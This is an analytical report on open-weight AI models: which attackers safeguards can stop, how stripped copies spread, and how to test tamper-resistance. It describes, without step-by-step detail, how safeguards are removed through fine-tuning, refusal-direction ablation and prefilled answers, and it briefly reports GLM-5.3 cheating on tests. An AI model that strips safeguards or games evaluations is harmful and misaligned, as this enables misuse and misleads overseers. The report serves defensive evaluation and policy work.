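Most governments can't call on a company like DeepSeek. They could pay for computing power, but they might struggle to hire engineers who have trained large models, and a government under sanctions might be unable to rent hundreds of data-centre chips in its own name. Google has caught Iranian and North Korean groups using Gemini, as one would expect if they had nothing comparable at home, but Chinese and Russian groups use commercial models too.

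These governments could still gain a lot from a capable model. Zhang points out that in February 2026, after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic can at least watch for such use and close accounts, unlike the developer of an open-weight model.

Refusal training would do little to slow such a program, because removing refusals takes few resources even for a model as large as GLM-5.3. Filtering out hazardous knowledge might do more, since the program would need suitable material to restore it and experts to check the model's answers. A program with neither would gain the most from the missing knowledge and be least able to restore it. A program with a good archive but too few experts is a harder case, because it could train a model on the archive to help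 the rest of its staff. There is no public evidence on how many governments are in that position.

Contractors and proxies often have even less. A military intelligence service backed Dougan's servers, but they still produced articles with chatbot messages in them. A government may also prefer its proxies to use public tools, because a custom model from a state laboratory could reveal who was behind an operation. But safeguards matter less to proxies when someone else has already removed them, as apparently happened with the models CopyCop used.

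### Which tier each kind of state actor belongs to

Tiers depend on what a group can do to a model, so "state actor" can't be a tier. Where a group's grade is a range, the lower end is what the group could do with its own people, and the upper end assumes that the government lends it engineers and equipment.

| Kind of state actor | Attacker tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| National AI or weapons program of a major state | Well-resourced actor | Has chips, engineers and private data, or can order a company to supply them |
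| Weapons program of a smaller state | Professional team, possibly well-resourced actor | May have money and hazardous data but few people who can train large models |
| Military research institute | Skilled developer to well-resourced actor | ChatBIT took one fine-tuning project, but a major state could provide much more |
| Intelligence service's hacking unit | Skilled developer to professional team | Can build agents and automated tools; no public evidence that any has retrained a model |
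| Police or propaganda office | Skilled developer to professional team | Runs local models at scale |
| Contractor or proxy | Ordinary user to skilled developer | CopyCop appears to use models that others stripped |

The intelligence units are the hardest to grade, because they are known to have used AI models but not to have altered them. Anthropic argues that intent now distinguishes state groups from criminals better than sophistication does, since lone hackers with an AI agent can run campaigns that used to require a team. That may be true of break-ins, but a major state can retrain a model with 3 trillion weights, which is still beyond a lone hacker who can direct Claude through an attack.

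## Deciding which attackers a safeguard should stop

AI companies' safety policies mostly describe attackers by how much they know about weapons or hacking, and seldom by how well they can alter a model. Zhang collected every description of an attacker from the twelve policies published by April 21, 2026. These attackers include near-beginners and people who work for states.

| Company | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Hacking |
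|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "a non-subject matter expert" | Someone "moderately skilled", for example with an undergraduate's understanding |
| Anthropic | From people with "basic technical backgrounds" to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | None named |
| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
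| OpenAI | From "novice" actors with a basic technical background to experts | "unilateral actors" |
| Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia | None named | None named |

Magic's description of an undergraduate attacker is the most useful entry, because a tester could recruit such a person and set the same budget and deadline. A tester couldn't do this for an attacker described only as "well-resourced".

Most of these descriptions concern who would become dangerous with a model's help. The developer of an open-weight model also has to consider who can remove the safeguard, which may be someone else. Of the twelve companies, G42 comes closest to addressing this, because it lists fine-tuning among the methods it expects attackers to use.

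Most of the companies that describe attackers in detail keep their weights private. Zhang notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not taken part. In July 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* reported that DeepSeek had published no safety evaluations for its models, and found no sign that leading open-weight developers tested their models after removing the safeguards. OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss a month later. Z.AI has since helped write the framework that defines the four attacker tiers, though each developer still has to choose among them.

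A developer could try to stop the many unskilled users, anyone who would publish a copy with the safeguards removed, or the strongest plausible attacker. It could also assume that every safeguard will fail and decide whether to release the model based on its capabilities alone.

### Stopping the unskilled majority

Most people who download a model will never try to remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues think many of them lack the skill or the incentive. A refusal may also put off someone who asks a dangerous question on impulse. Refusal training adds little to the cost of a model, so a developer has few reasons to leave it out.

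The share of users that a safeguard stops is a poor measure of its value. If one user in ten thousand wants to do serious harm, a safeguard that stops 99.99% of users could still stop none of the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues are more concerned about highly motivated malicious actors than about the unskilled majority.

Some researchers deliberately design safeguards against weak attackers. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a component that a developer adds to a model before release. Fine-tuning normally sends corrections back through the model's layers. When a training example is harmful, the component blocks those corrections, so the earlier layers learn little from that example. The researchers assume an attacker with one data-centre chip and about 100 harmful examples. They also assume that the attacker won't delete, bypass or replace the component,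 because they expect that to take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning.

They ignore stronger attackers on the grounds that someone with much greater resources could train or adapt a different harmful model instead. That is reasonable for an attacker with a frontier developer's resources, but most attackers with more than one chip have far less. Anthropic put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals at about $1,200, and nobody could train a model like GLM-5.3 for that much. An attacker with $1,200 would do best to tamper with the released model, unless an equally capable one with weaker protection was available.

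### Stopping everyone who would publish

The larger problem with aiming at unskilled users is that they can simply download a stripped copy, as The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people who work on biosecurity policy, points out. Tse and colleagues conclude that the interaction between attacker tiers matters more than any tier alone. Their reasoning amounts to a simple rule:

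effective tier = the higher of the attacker's own tier and the highest tier among people who publish

A safeguard may stop ordinary users but not skilled developers. If one skilled developer removes the safeguard and publishes a copy without it, any ordinary user who finds that copy can use it without having to remove the safeguard themselves. The safeguard then stops only people who don't look for such a copy or can't run one.

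The rule depends on attackers' willingness to share a stripped model as well as their skill. A government laboratory could strip the safeguards from almost any model, but it has little reason to share the result. Hobbyists are less skilled but share freely, so they do more to set the effective tier. A company that sells access to a stripped model has the same effect on its customers as if it had published the model.

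It follows that a safeguard has to stop every would-be publisher, which is much harder than stopping most of them. If *n* people try independently and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

10a Labs found more than a thousand producers, so take *n* = 1,000. If each has a 1% chance of succeeding, at least one almost certainly will. If each has a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 63%. It falls below 10% only when each producer's chance is about 0.01% or less.

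Real attempts aren't independent, because producers use the same tools and copy one another's methods. If a safeguard defeats every known method, a thousand more attempts with those methods will also fail. The outcome then depends less on the number of producers than on whether one of them can invent a new method, which a turnkey tool may then make available to everyone. A developer should therefore judge its safeguard against the most skilled publisher it can expect, rather than the average one.

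A safeguard that eventually fails can still be worth having if it delays the first stripped copy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had tested, trailed the best private models by four to seven months at hacking. Defenders with access to the private models can use that time to find and fix flaws. A safeguard that delayed stripped copies by three months would give them up to three more months. GLM-5.3's refusals added almost no time, because modified versions appeared within days.

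### Aiming at the strongest attacker

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends testing open-weight models for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining. Tse and colleagues would judge a model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of its weights. Anthropic's policy, as Zhang quotes it, refers at its highest level to the "strongest and most plausible threat actors".

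This is good advice for measuring how dangerous a model could become. If a well-resourced team spends months trying to make a model useful for weapons and fails, weaker attackers will probably fail too. OpenAI relied on that inference when it released gpt-oss. But if the team succeeds, that doesn't show that a hobbyist could do the same.

Even a failed attack by a strong team can't rule out danger, because a state weapons laboratory may have data that no AI company has, and later attackers will have better methods. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Canadian research institute Mila, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

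The advice doesn't apply to choosing a target tier. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and a well-resourced actor can do that. A developer that named this tier as its target would be promising something nobody knows how to do. It would also be focusing on the attackers who gain least from a released model, since a major state has its own models and experts.

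It makes more sense to choose the attacker used to measure danger separately from the attackers the safeguard should stop. A developer can measure danger by imitating the strongest attacker it can, then design the safeguard to stop a weaker tier. If it reports only the danger measurement, readers may mistake a finding about the model's abilities for one about how well its refusals resist tampering.

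### Deciding on release by capability alone

If safeguards can't stop the attackers who matter, a developer could ignore the safeguards and assess only what the model can do without them. Uren sees this attitude in a June 2026 warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. In Uren's reading, the agencies no longer believe anyone can limit powerful hacking tools to well-intentioned people, and they want organisations to prepare.

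Tse and colleagues partly accept this reasoning. They sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer may publish a green model's weights in full, but a model is green only if the risk stays acceptable after someone has removed its safeguards or retrained it for harm. Developers would give restricted or gradual access to yellow models and suspend the release of red ones. Tse and colleagues also want developers of open-weight models to set a lower threshold for treating an ability as dangerous than developers of private models would.

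Deciding by capability stops a developer from excusing a dangerous release by pointing to refusals that will last a week. It still rewards filtering hazardous material out of the training data, because filtering changes what the model can do.

The decision should depend on more than a model's capability. Tse and colleagues also consider how well society could withstand the harm, so the same model might be unacceptable before hospitals and power companies improve their defences and acceptable afterwards. The benefits of the model matter too. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor models and act as they improved. Open-weight models have since become far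 more capable, so that conclusion is weak support for releasing one today.

A developer must also decide what to measure its model's risk against. Many people favour measuring marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools make possible. If a rival has published an equally capable model, the added risk may be close to zero. But Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases compound. If ten developers in turn each add 3% to the risk and call it negligible, the total rises by 34%.

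### A worked decision

This invented example shows how much depends on people who publish copies of a model with the safeguards removed. Suppose 1,000,000 people use a model and 100 of them are hostile. Of those 100, 90 are ordinary users, eight are skilled developers and two have a professional team behind them. The 999,900 harmless users include 300 skilled developers who would publish a copy without safeguards if they could make one.

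The developer can choose between two safeguards. Safeguard A stops ordinary users, including those with turnkey tools. Safeguard B also stops every would-be publisher. Since the publishers are skilled developers, B stops the eight hostile skilled developers too. The two professional teams can defeat either safeguard, but they do not share their copies.

Suppose that if a stripped copy appears, all the hostile skilled developers and 72 of the 90 hostile ordinary users find it. The other 18 ordinary users give up.

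| Situation | Hostile users with an unprotected model |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 100 |
| Safeguard A, and nobody publishes | 10 |
| Safeguard A, and somebody publishes | 82 |
| Safeguard B holds | 2 |
| Safeguard B fails, and somebody publishes | 82 |

Safeguard A stops only 18 of the 100, because 300 people are able and willing to publish and someone almost certainly will. A developer that didn't account for publishing would expect it to stop 90. Safeguard B stops 98 as long as it holds.

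B doesn't have to be perfect to be the better choice. If *q* is the chance that somebody defeats it and publishes, the expected number of hostile users with an unprotected model is:

2 × (1 − *q*) + 82 × *q* = 2 + 80*q*

At *q* = 0.5 that is 42, about half as many as with A. Even at *q* = 0.9 it is 74.

The same method can measure delay. Suppose B holds for six months and the model stays useful to attackers for two years. With A, 82 hostile users have the model for 24 months, or 1,968 user-months. With B, two have it for the first six months and 82 have it for the next 18, or 1,488 user-months. B therefore cuts hostile use by 24%, even though it fails after a quarter of the model's useful life.

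Changing either of two further assumptions could reverse the decision. If an equally capable stripped model is already available, the hostile users will take that one, and B will achieve almost nothing. B might also get in the way of legitimate work. If it prevented 1% of the harmless users from adapting the model, about 10,000 people would lose that ability in order to keep the model from 80 hostile users. That would be a bad trade if the hostile users wanted to write spam, but a very good one if any of them could start a pandemic.

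Counting hostile users also treats all 100 as equally dangerous. If only three of them have worked in a laboratory, those three matter far more for biological weapons than the other 97, and all three may have only an ordinary user's skill with models.

### Biology: what novices gain

Two trials from early 2026 tested whether AI helps people without training in biology. In February, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

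In March, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley published a study in which novices answered biosecurity questions. According to Zhang, some could use several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, while others had only ordinary internet search. Those with the models were about four times as accurate.

The results are compatible, because a model can correctly answer a written question but the novice still has to keep cells alive and notice when a procedure has gone wrong. The laboratory trial is better evidence about whether a novice could make a weapon, since that requires practical work. The other study is better evidence about planning, and about people who already have practical skills but lack specific knowledge.

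Both trials used models from 2025, so their results may not hold for current models. A trial with 153 people could also miss a modest benefit. On written tests, models have come close to specialists. Zhang reports that OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on the practical know-how and troubleshooting that laboratory work requires. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading private model, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

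The trials offer direct and somewhat reassuring evidence about the attacker Amazon describes, the "non-subject matter expert". They offer little evidence about Anthropic's "expert-backed teams" or a radicalised microbiology graduate. For biology, a safeguard should therefore mainly be able to stop people who have some training and want a model to fill the gaps in it. Many of them can't alter a model themselves, so they will depend on a copy that someone else has altered.

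The type of safeguard is especially important because hundreds of hobbyists can remove refusals and will publish the result, usually for reasons unrelated to biology. Someone who wants a model to write violent fiction will also strip its refusals about pathogens, perhaps without thinking about them. But that hobbyist has no reason to restore biological knowledge that a developer filtered out, and lacks the material and expertise to do so. Filtering therefore stops most attackers, as well as most of the people who would otherwise publish a model that can help with pathogens.

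The Counterfactual, by contrast, warns that fine-tuning on virology protocols or similar texts could make an open-weight model "dramatically more capable". That claim seems too strong for a filtered model, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models stayed well below the unfiltered ones even after extensive training on such texts. The concern is more serious for a model that learned most of the subject in pretraining.

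A developer that filters its training data well could reasonably aim to stop a professional team that has neither hazardous data nor a biology specialist. It should state both conditions in its target, because a team with a virologist and a private archive of hazardous data is a different attacker, even though it belongs to the same tier.

### Hacking: the GLM-5.3 study

In hacking, people don't need a laboratory, and a model can carry out much of the work itself. Anthropic's September 2026 study of GLM-5.3 compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, a private model that Anthropic had announced five months earlier and offered only to selected defenders. Vonk gives the results of two tests:

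| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Build a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Take full control of how an open-source program runs | 4% of 100 tasks | 6% of 100 tasks |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both scored zero on the second test, and Anthropic interprets this as a sign that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold.

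Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards and got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts with simple techniques. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Even ordinary users can therefore get past GLM-5.3's refusals, so an attacker may not need a copy with the refusals removed.

Anthropic sells a competing product, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 capable. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the company Irregular saw it succeed at attacks with several stages. Irregular also found the model breaking its instructions, so a high score on a hacking test may partly reflect cheating.

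Nobody has shown how much a beginner gains from the model. Anthropic's researchers did not have to give it much attention, but they are experts who know which targets to choose and what to do with a result. A trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran, with novices attacking a practice network, would be much more informative.

By October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to the AI commentator Nathan Lambert, cited in Blanco (2026), *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but investigators may take months to trace an attack, if they can link it to a model at all.

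Attack and defence in cybersecurity draw on the same skills, so filtering helps less than it does in biology, and strict refusals also hinder defenders. Defenders benefit greatly from models with these skills. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

Zhang doubts that this benefit will outweigh the danger, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to guard against all of them. Zhang also cites an early poll of experts, which suggests that attackers have the advantage, at least in the short term.

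It is reasonable to expect refusals to stop ordinary users who only type requests for help with hacking, but GLM-5.3's refusals failed to do so. Developers cannot justify claiming that any current safeguard stops skilled developers or the people who download their modified copies. The developer of a model as capable as GLM-5.3 should therefore assume that attackers will have it without refusals when deciding whether and when to publish the weights.

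### Where each population falls

The next table places the populations in the four tiers. "Most", "some" and "few" are judgements based on the available cases, because nobody has surveyed these groups. The last column matters most for a developer whose safeguard might stop publishers.

| Population | Ordinary user | Skilled developer | Professional team | Well-resourced actor | Do they rely on other people's stripped copies? |
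|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists who use stripped models | Most | Some | Few | None known | Mostly |
| Producers of stripped models | Some, probably rising | Most, up to March 2026 | Few | None known | No |
| Criminals | Most | Some | Few | None known | Some do; most misuse commercial services |
| Sexual abusers | Most | Some | None known | None known | Partly; some train and share their own adapters |
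| Extremists | Most | Few | None known | None known | Unknown, but few could make their own |
| State contractors and proxies | Some | Some | None known | None known | At least one apparently does |
| State hacking units and propaganda offices | None known | Some | Some | None known | Unknown |
| National AI and weapons programs | None | None | Smaller states | Major states | No need to |

Producers are the smallest of the non-state groups that anyone has counted. Most of them mean no harm, but they largely determine what the criminals and extremists in the first column can get. A developer that looked only at hostile groups would leave producers out of its threat assessment.

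Some sexual abusers adapt image generators themselves, so a safeguard that stopped every hobbyist who produces altered models would not stop them. Many fraudsters would get past a safeguard against tampering, whichever tier of attacker it targeted, because an unaltered model will answer their harmless-looking requests.

For harms where stripped copies matter, the target tier should match the most capable people likely to publish one. These are skilled developers for a small model with ordinary refusal training, but may be professional teams for a model as large as GLM-5.3. A model developer that can't meet that target can still say that its refusals deter casual misuse, as long as it doesn't claim to have stopped the hostile users who will download somebody else's stripped copy.

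## Testing a safeguard against the chosen attackers

Once a developer has chosen a target tier, it still has to decide what resources, including time, a tester playing that attacker may use. Two testers imitating a "skilled developer" can reach opposite results if one gets an afternoon and the other gets a month.

### What each tier may use

Tse and colleagues list the methods available to each tier but set no budgets or deadlines. RAND's first three levels include reasonable ones, so the table below combines the two scales. The numbers of attempts are judgement calls, and a developer could justify different ones.

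| Tier | Methods | Data | Computing | People and time | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Published jailbreaks, turnkey tools, stripped copies and hosted versions | Whatever comes with the tools | A gaming computer, or up to $1,000 of rented chips | One person, several days | Five with each tool, as supplied |
| Skilled developer | Also public software for fine-tuning, adapters and editing; adapting tools; removing added components | Public datasets and a few hundred home-made examples | One server, up to $10,000 | One person, one month | About 100, with varied settings |
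| Professional team | Also retraining all the weights and combining methods | Anything the team can legally buy or collect | Several servers, up to $1 million | Ten people, three months | Several hundred |
| Well-resourced actor | Also a model developer's own training tools and unpublished methods | Private data made by experts | More than $1 million | A full development team, six months or more | As many as the budget allows |

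At $2 an hour per chip, $10,000 rents an eight-chip server for about 26 days, which is roughly when the skilled developer's time also runs out.

Each tier also gets everything the weaker tiers have. Testers often skip this, even though a team of experts who only fine-tune may fail where a hobbyist with a free editing tool would succeed. Testers in every tier should also know how the safeguard works, because real attackers can read about it. A test for biology or hacking should also state what the attacker knows about the subject, as in "skilled developer, no training in biology".

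The number of attempts matters because once one attacker publishes a success, everybody else can use it. If a method works once in 20 runs on average, a tester who tries it five times will miss it 77% of the time, while one who tries it 100 times will almost certainly find it. Even if all *n* attempts fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). A 3% success rate is therefore still possible after a hundred failures, and that is high if a thousand people might try. This calculation applies only to repeated runs of the same method, not to methods that nobody tried. Because one success is enough, a developer should also report the most successful attack rather than the average.

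A developer can't fully test a safeguard against ordinary users before release, because no stripped copies exist yet for them to download. It can instead test against the most skilled people likely to publish one. After release, it should find and test published copies too, since some may refuse less often than the ones it made in testing, as Young found.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

Tests should measure whether a tampered model is still useful as well as how often it refuses, because tampering can ruin a model. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tools for comparing attacks and defences, tries each attack with many settings but requires the altered model to remain useful. Without that requirement, some altered models looked dangerous because they complied with every request, even though they had lost much of their ability to help.

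*The Safety Gap Toolkit* combines compliance and knowledge in one score:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects × share of dangerous requests answered

The questions are multiple-choice and mostly harmless in themselves. The toolkit reads the model's preferred answer from its probabilities for A, B, C and D, so it can measure the model's knowledge even if the model would refuse to answer. Its test of deliberate tampering represents an attack by a skilled developer, since it fine-tunes the model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers and can run on one eight-chip server for nearly all the models it covers.

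Suppose a model gets 70% of the questions right and answers 5% of dangerous requests. Its score is 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5%. If tampering makes it answer 95% of those requests without changing its accuracy, the score rises to 66.5%. But a model with no relevant knowledge would still get a quarter of the questions right by guessing, so it would score about 24% if it answered 95% of dangerous requests. A developer that filters its training data should therefore report accuracy separately, next to the accuracy expected from guessing.

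Many safety tests involve no tampering. In Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), testers could only send prompts to the model through its online interface. When they adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails outside the model recovered between 18 and 47 points, but anyone who runs the downloaded weights can leave them out. The test covers an ordinary user who only types prompts, but not one with a turnkey tool, so the model could do considerably worse against the same tier of attacker.

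*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More* (2025) argues for changing a model's weights and internal activity during tests, and compares this to designing a building to hold several times its expected load. For open-weight models, the comparison makes prompt-only testing look more adequate than it is, because tampering is one of the attacks these models should be expected to face.

### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

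The best-documented test against the top tier of attackers is OpenAI's from August 2025, in which it fine-tuned its own open-weight model for harm before release. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported doing this.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and at least $1 million for computing, and who can collect specialist data. This attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can train an existing one much further. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own tools for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores.

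The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions. On a test about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the altered model beat the approximate score for human experts. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that.

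OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals. O3 is an OpenAI model whose weights are private. The altered gpt-oss scored one point better than o3 on a test of practical know-how and worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI's summary that gpt-oss "underperforms" o3 is therefore slightly too reassuring for biology. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

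The altered model was generally the best open-weight model in biology. It scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing on SecureBio's tests, and roughly matched Kimi K2 on practical know-how. But on most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as the released gpt-oss without a browser. OpenAI did not give the rival models the same extra training, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This strengthens its conclusion that gpt-oss added little to the existing risk.

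Extra training did almost nothing to improve the model's hacking. After it trained on 264 practice challenges, its improvement on professional-level ones was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Removing refusals couldn't help, because the released gpt-oss had never refused in these tests. Most failures came from poor time management, misused tools and giving up too early.

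Repeated attempts could partly make up for that weakness. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws can tolerate that many failures, but one trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network can't.

OpenAI's test represents a well-resourced attacker, but not the strongest one. The researchers describe their training data as fairly small. They also did not put back the hazardous documents they filtered out of pretraining, which a state laboratory with its own archive might do. The filter seems to have been weak. It roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way.

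The result is also dated, because the test compared the model with others available at the time. Performing below o3 was reassuring in August 2025, but methods for improving models have advanced since then. An attacker can apply the newer methods to the same weights, so a developer that relies on such a test should repeat it.

### Filtered models under attack

To filter hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, O'Brien and colleagues first searched each document for terms common in hazardous papers. The strictest version of the filter removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A gentler version used a small AI model to check some of the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

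The researchers had to fix the knowledge test because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. They removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and added a version that doesn't show the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

The finding that filtered models resist 10,000 steps of fine-tuning comes from four runs, two that changed all the weights and two that trained adapters. In another test, ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles quickly undid a safeguard added after pretraining but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

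Each 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which costs $68 at $2 an hour per chip. Casper and colleagues likewise warn that an attack of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars, and that nobody knows how far the need for training data would hold an attacker back. Developers should therefore report how much money, time and data an attack takes, as well as how many steps.

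Tse and colleagues class retraining all the weights as work for a professional team. But a skilled developer could afford it for a model of this size, and the researchers used a collection of papers that someone else had assembled. Their test best represents a skilled developer with good data and no biologist. It included only four fine-tuning runs, well short of 100 attempts, and other settings might have worked better.

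To measure how much information from outside the model weakens filtering, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models then answered well, as did the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, stopped the filtered models from answering well. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts.

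O'Brien and colleagues argue that such a model offers limited help, because anyone who can find the right paper can also read it. This is convincing when one abstract answers the question, but less so when an attacker has forty papers and doesn't know which matter. A model with no background in the subject might also be poor at choosing among them, but Casper and colleagues know of no test of this in large models.

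### Attacks that involve no training

Fine-tuning is often the wrong attack to test first, since cheaper ones are available. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested three small models without retraining them:

- Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary chat model.
- SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers built safety into its pretraining.
- Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a "self-destructive" safeguard, a type meant to ruin the model if someone fine-tunes it for harm.

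In one kind of attack, the researchers gave the model a malicious system prompt and wrote the opening words of its answer, which the model then continued. In the other, they removed the refusal direction from the model's internal activity. Harmful answers increased substantially on safety tests, including from models whose safeguards were meant to resist harmful fine-tuning. Neither attack involves fine-tuning, so it would not trigger a safeguard that reacts to fine-tuning.

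Anyone who runs a model at home can change its system prompt, and many programs also let the user write the start of the model's answer. In a test, these two attacks represent an ordinary user. An ordinary user can also remove the refusal direction if a turnkey tool supports the model, but without one this takes a skilled developer.

*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* measured how well such attacks work against defences designed to survive fine-tuning. Before the attacks, the defended models gave harmful answers less than 10% of the time on three sets of prompts. Abliteration or a prewritten opening raised that rate to between 16% and 97%. Some defences therefore held up fairly well while others failed almost completely, and a developer couldn't have predicted this difference from fine-tuning tests.

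### Why defences pass the wrong test

Scripted fine-tuning is a useful test because researchers can run the same script against every defence, count the steps and compare the results. But most hostile users are ordinary users, who are more likely to run a ready-made tool or download a copy with the safeguards already removed. A defence can therefore resist fine-tuning better than any earlier one and still make no difference to these users.

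Testing with fixed scripts also overstates how well a defence resists fine-tuning itself. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *One Step to the Side*, point out that researchers have mostly tested recent defences against attacks that don't take the defence into account. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, whereas outside testers typically break the same kinds of defence within several hundred steps. A developer should have someone else test the safeguard, preferably someone who wants it to fail.

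Testing only one version of an edit causes the same problem. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) applied one editing procedure to ten models and gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after the edit. Models trained with several safety measures, such as filtered data, cautionary rewrites of unsafe text and examples of refusals, still refused most harmful requests. Models trained with fewer measures lost much more of their tendency to refuse.

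The researchers conclude that spreading safety across a model's training makes it harder to edit out. That may be true, but Qwen3, an ordinary model trained without such measures, lost no refusals in their test, even though producers routinely strip refusals from Qwen models. Most likely, this version of the edit didn't work on Qwen3, and it may not have worked properly on the specially trained models either. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that a safety-pretrained model of the same size was brittle.

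Developers can also train models to resist editing. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) proposes simulating abliteration while teaching a model to refuse, and reports that this made both abliteration and fine-tuning less successful. But a safeguard that suppresses answers without removing the underlying knowledge remains vulnerable to simple attacks, according to the paper.

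### Gradient Immunity's exclusions

*Gradient Immunity*, by Huang and colleagues, is unusually clear about which attackers it leaves out: anyone whose resources far exceed one chip and about 100 harmful examples, and anyone who removes the blocking component.

Within those limits, fine-tuning a model with the component didn't change the success rate of harmful requests in any of the six combinations of model and test set that the researchers tried. On one test set, the rate stayed at 4% for a Qwen model and 1% for a Llama model. Without a safeguard, fine-tuning raised those rates to 55% and 74%.

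The set-up nearly guarantees this result, because the simulated attacker could change only weights that come before the component and used harmful examples that the researchers had also used to build or adjust it. They set the component to block every one of those examples, so the attack couldn't change the model. The experiment shows that the blocking works as designed, but not how well it would work on examples the defender has never seen. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that harmful examples that get past the component can gradually weaken it. On the hardest test set, the component also blocked 21% of harmless examples for Qwen and 31% for Llama.

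The experiments don't establish that removing the component would take far more effort than fine-tuning, as Huang and colleagues assume. A companion part cancels the component's effect, so removing both would leave the model's answers unchanged. Removing them would take a lot of effort only if the developer had blended both into the surrounding weights. The researchers discuss how to do that in theory, but a developer would have to implement the blending and have someone try to undo it.

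Abliteration is cheaper than fine-tuning, so its cost can't justify leaving it out of the tests. The component acts only when someone trains the model, so it gives no protection against abliteration, which involves no training.

The exclusions are reasonable for an early experiment on whether blocking can stop a model from learning, and Huang and colleagues don't present the component as a finished product. They would not be reasonable in a claim about a released model, because the tested attacker is weaker than a skilled developer, who could try to remove the component, and lacks a tool that ordinary users already have. The model's developer could cite these results only as evidence that the component resists small fine-tuning runs on familiar data while it remains in place.

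### Wording the claim

Suppose a developer writes this about an imaginary model:

> Model X has robust, tamper-resistant safeguards that withstood extensive testing by experts.

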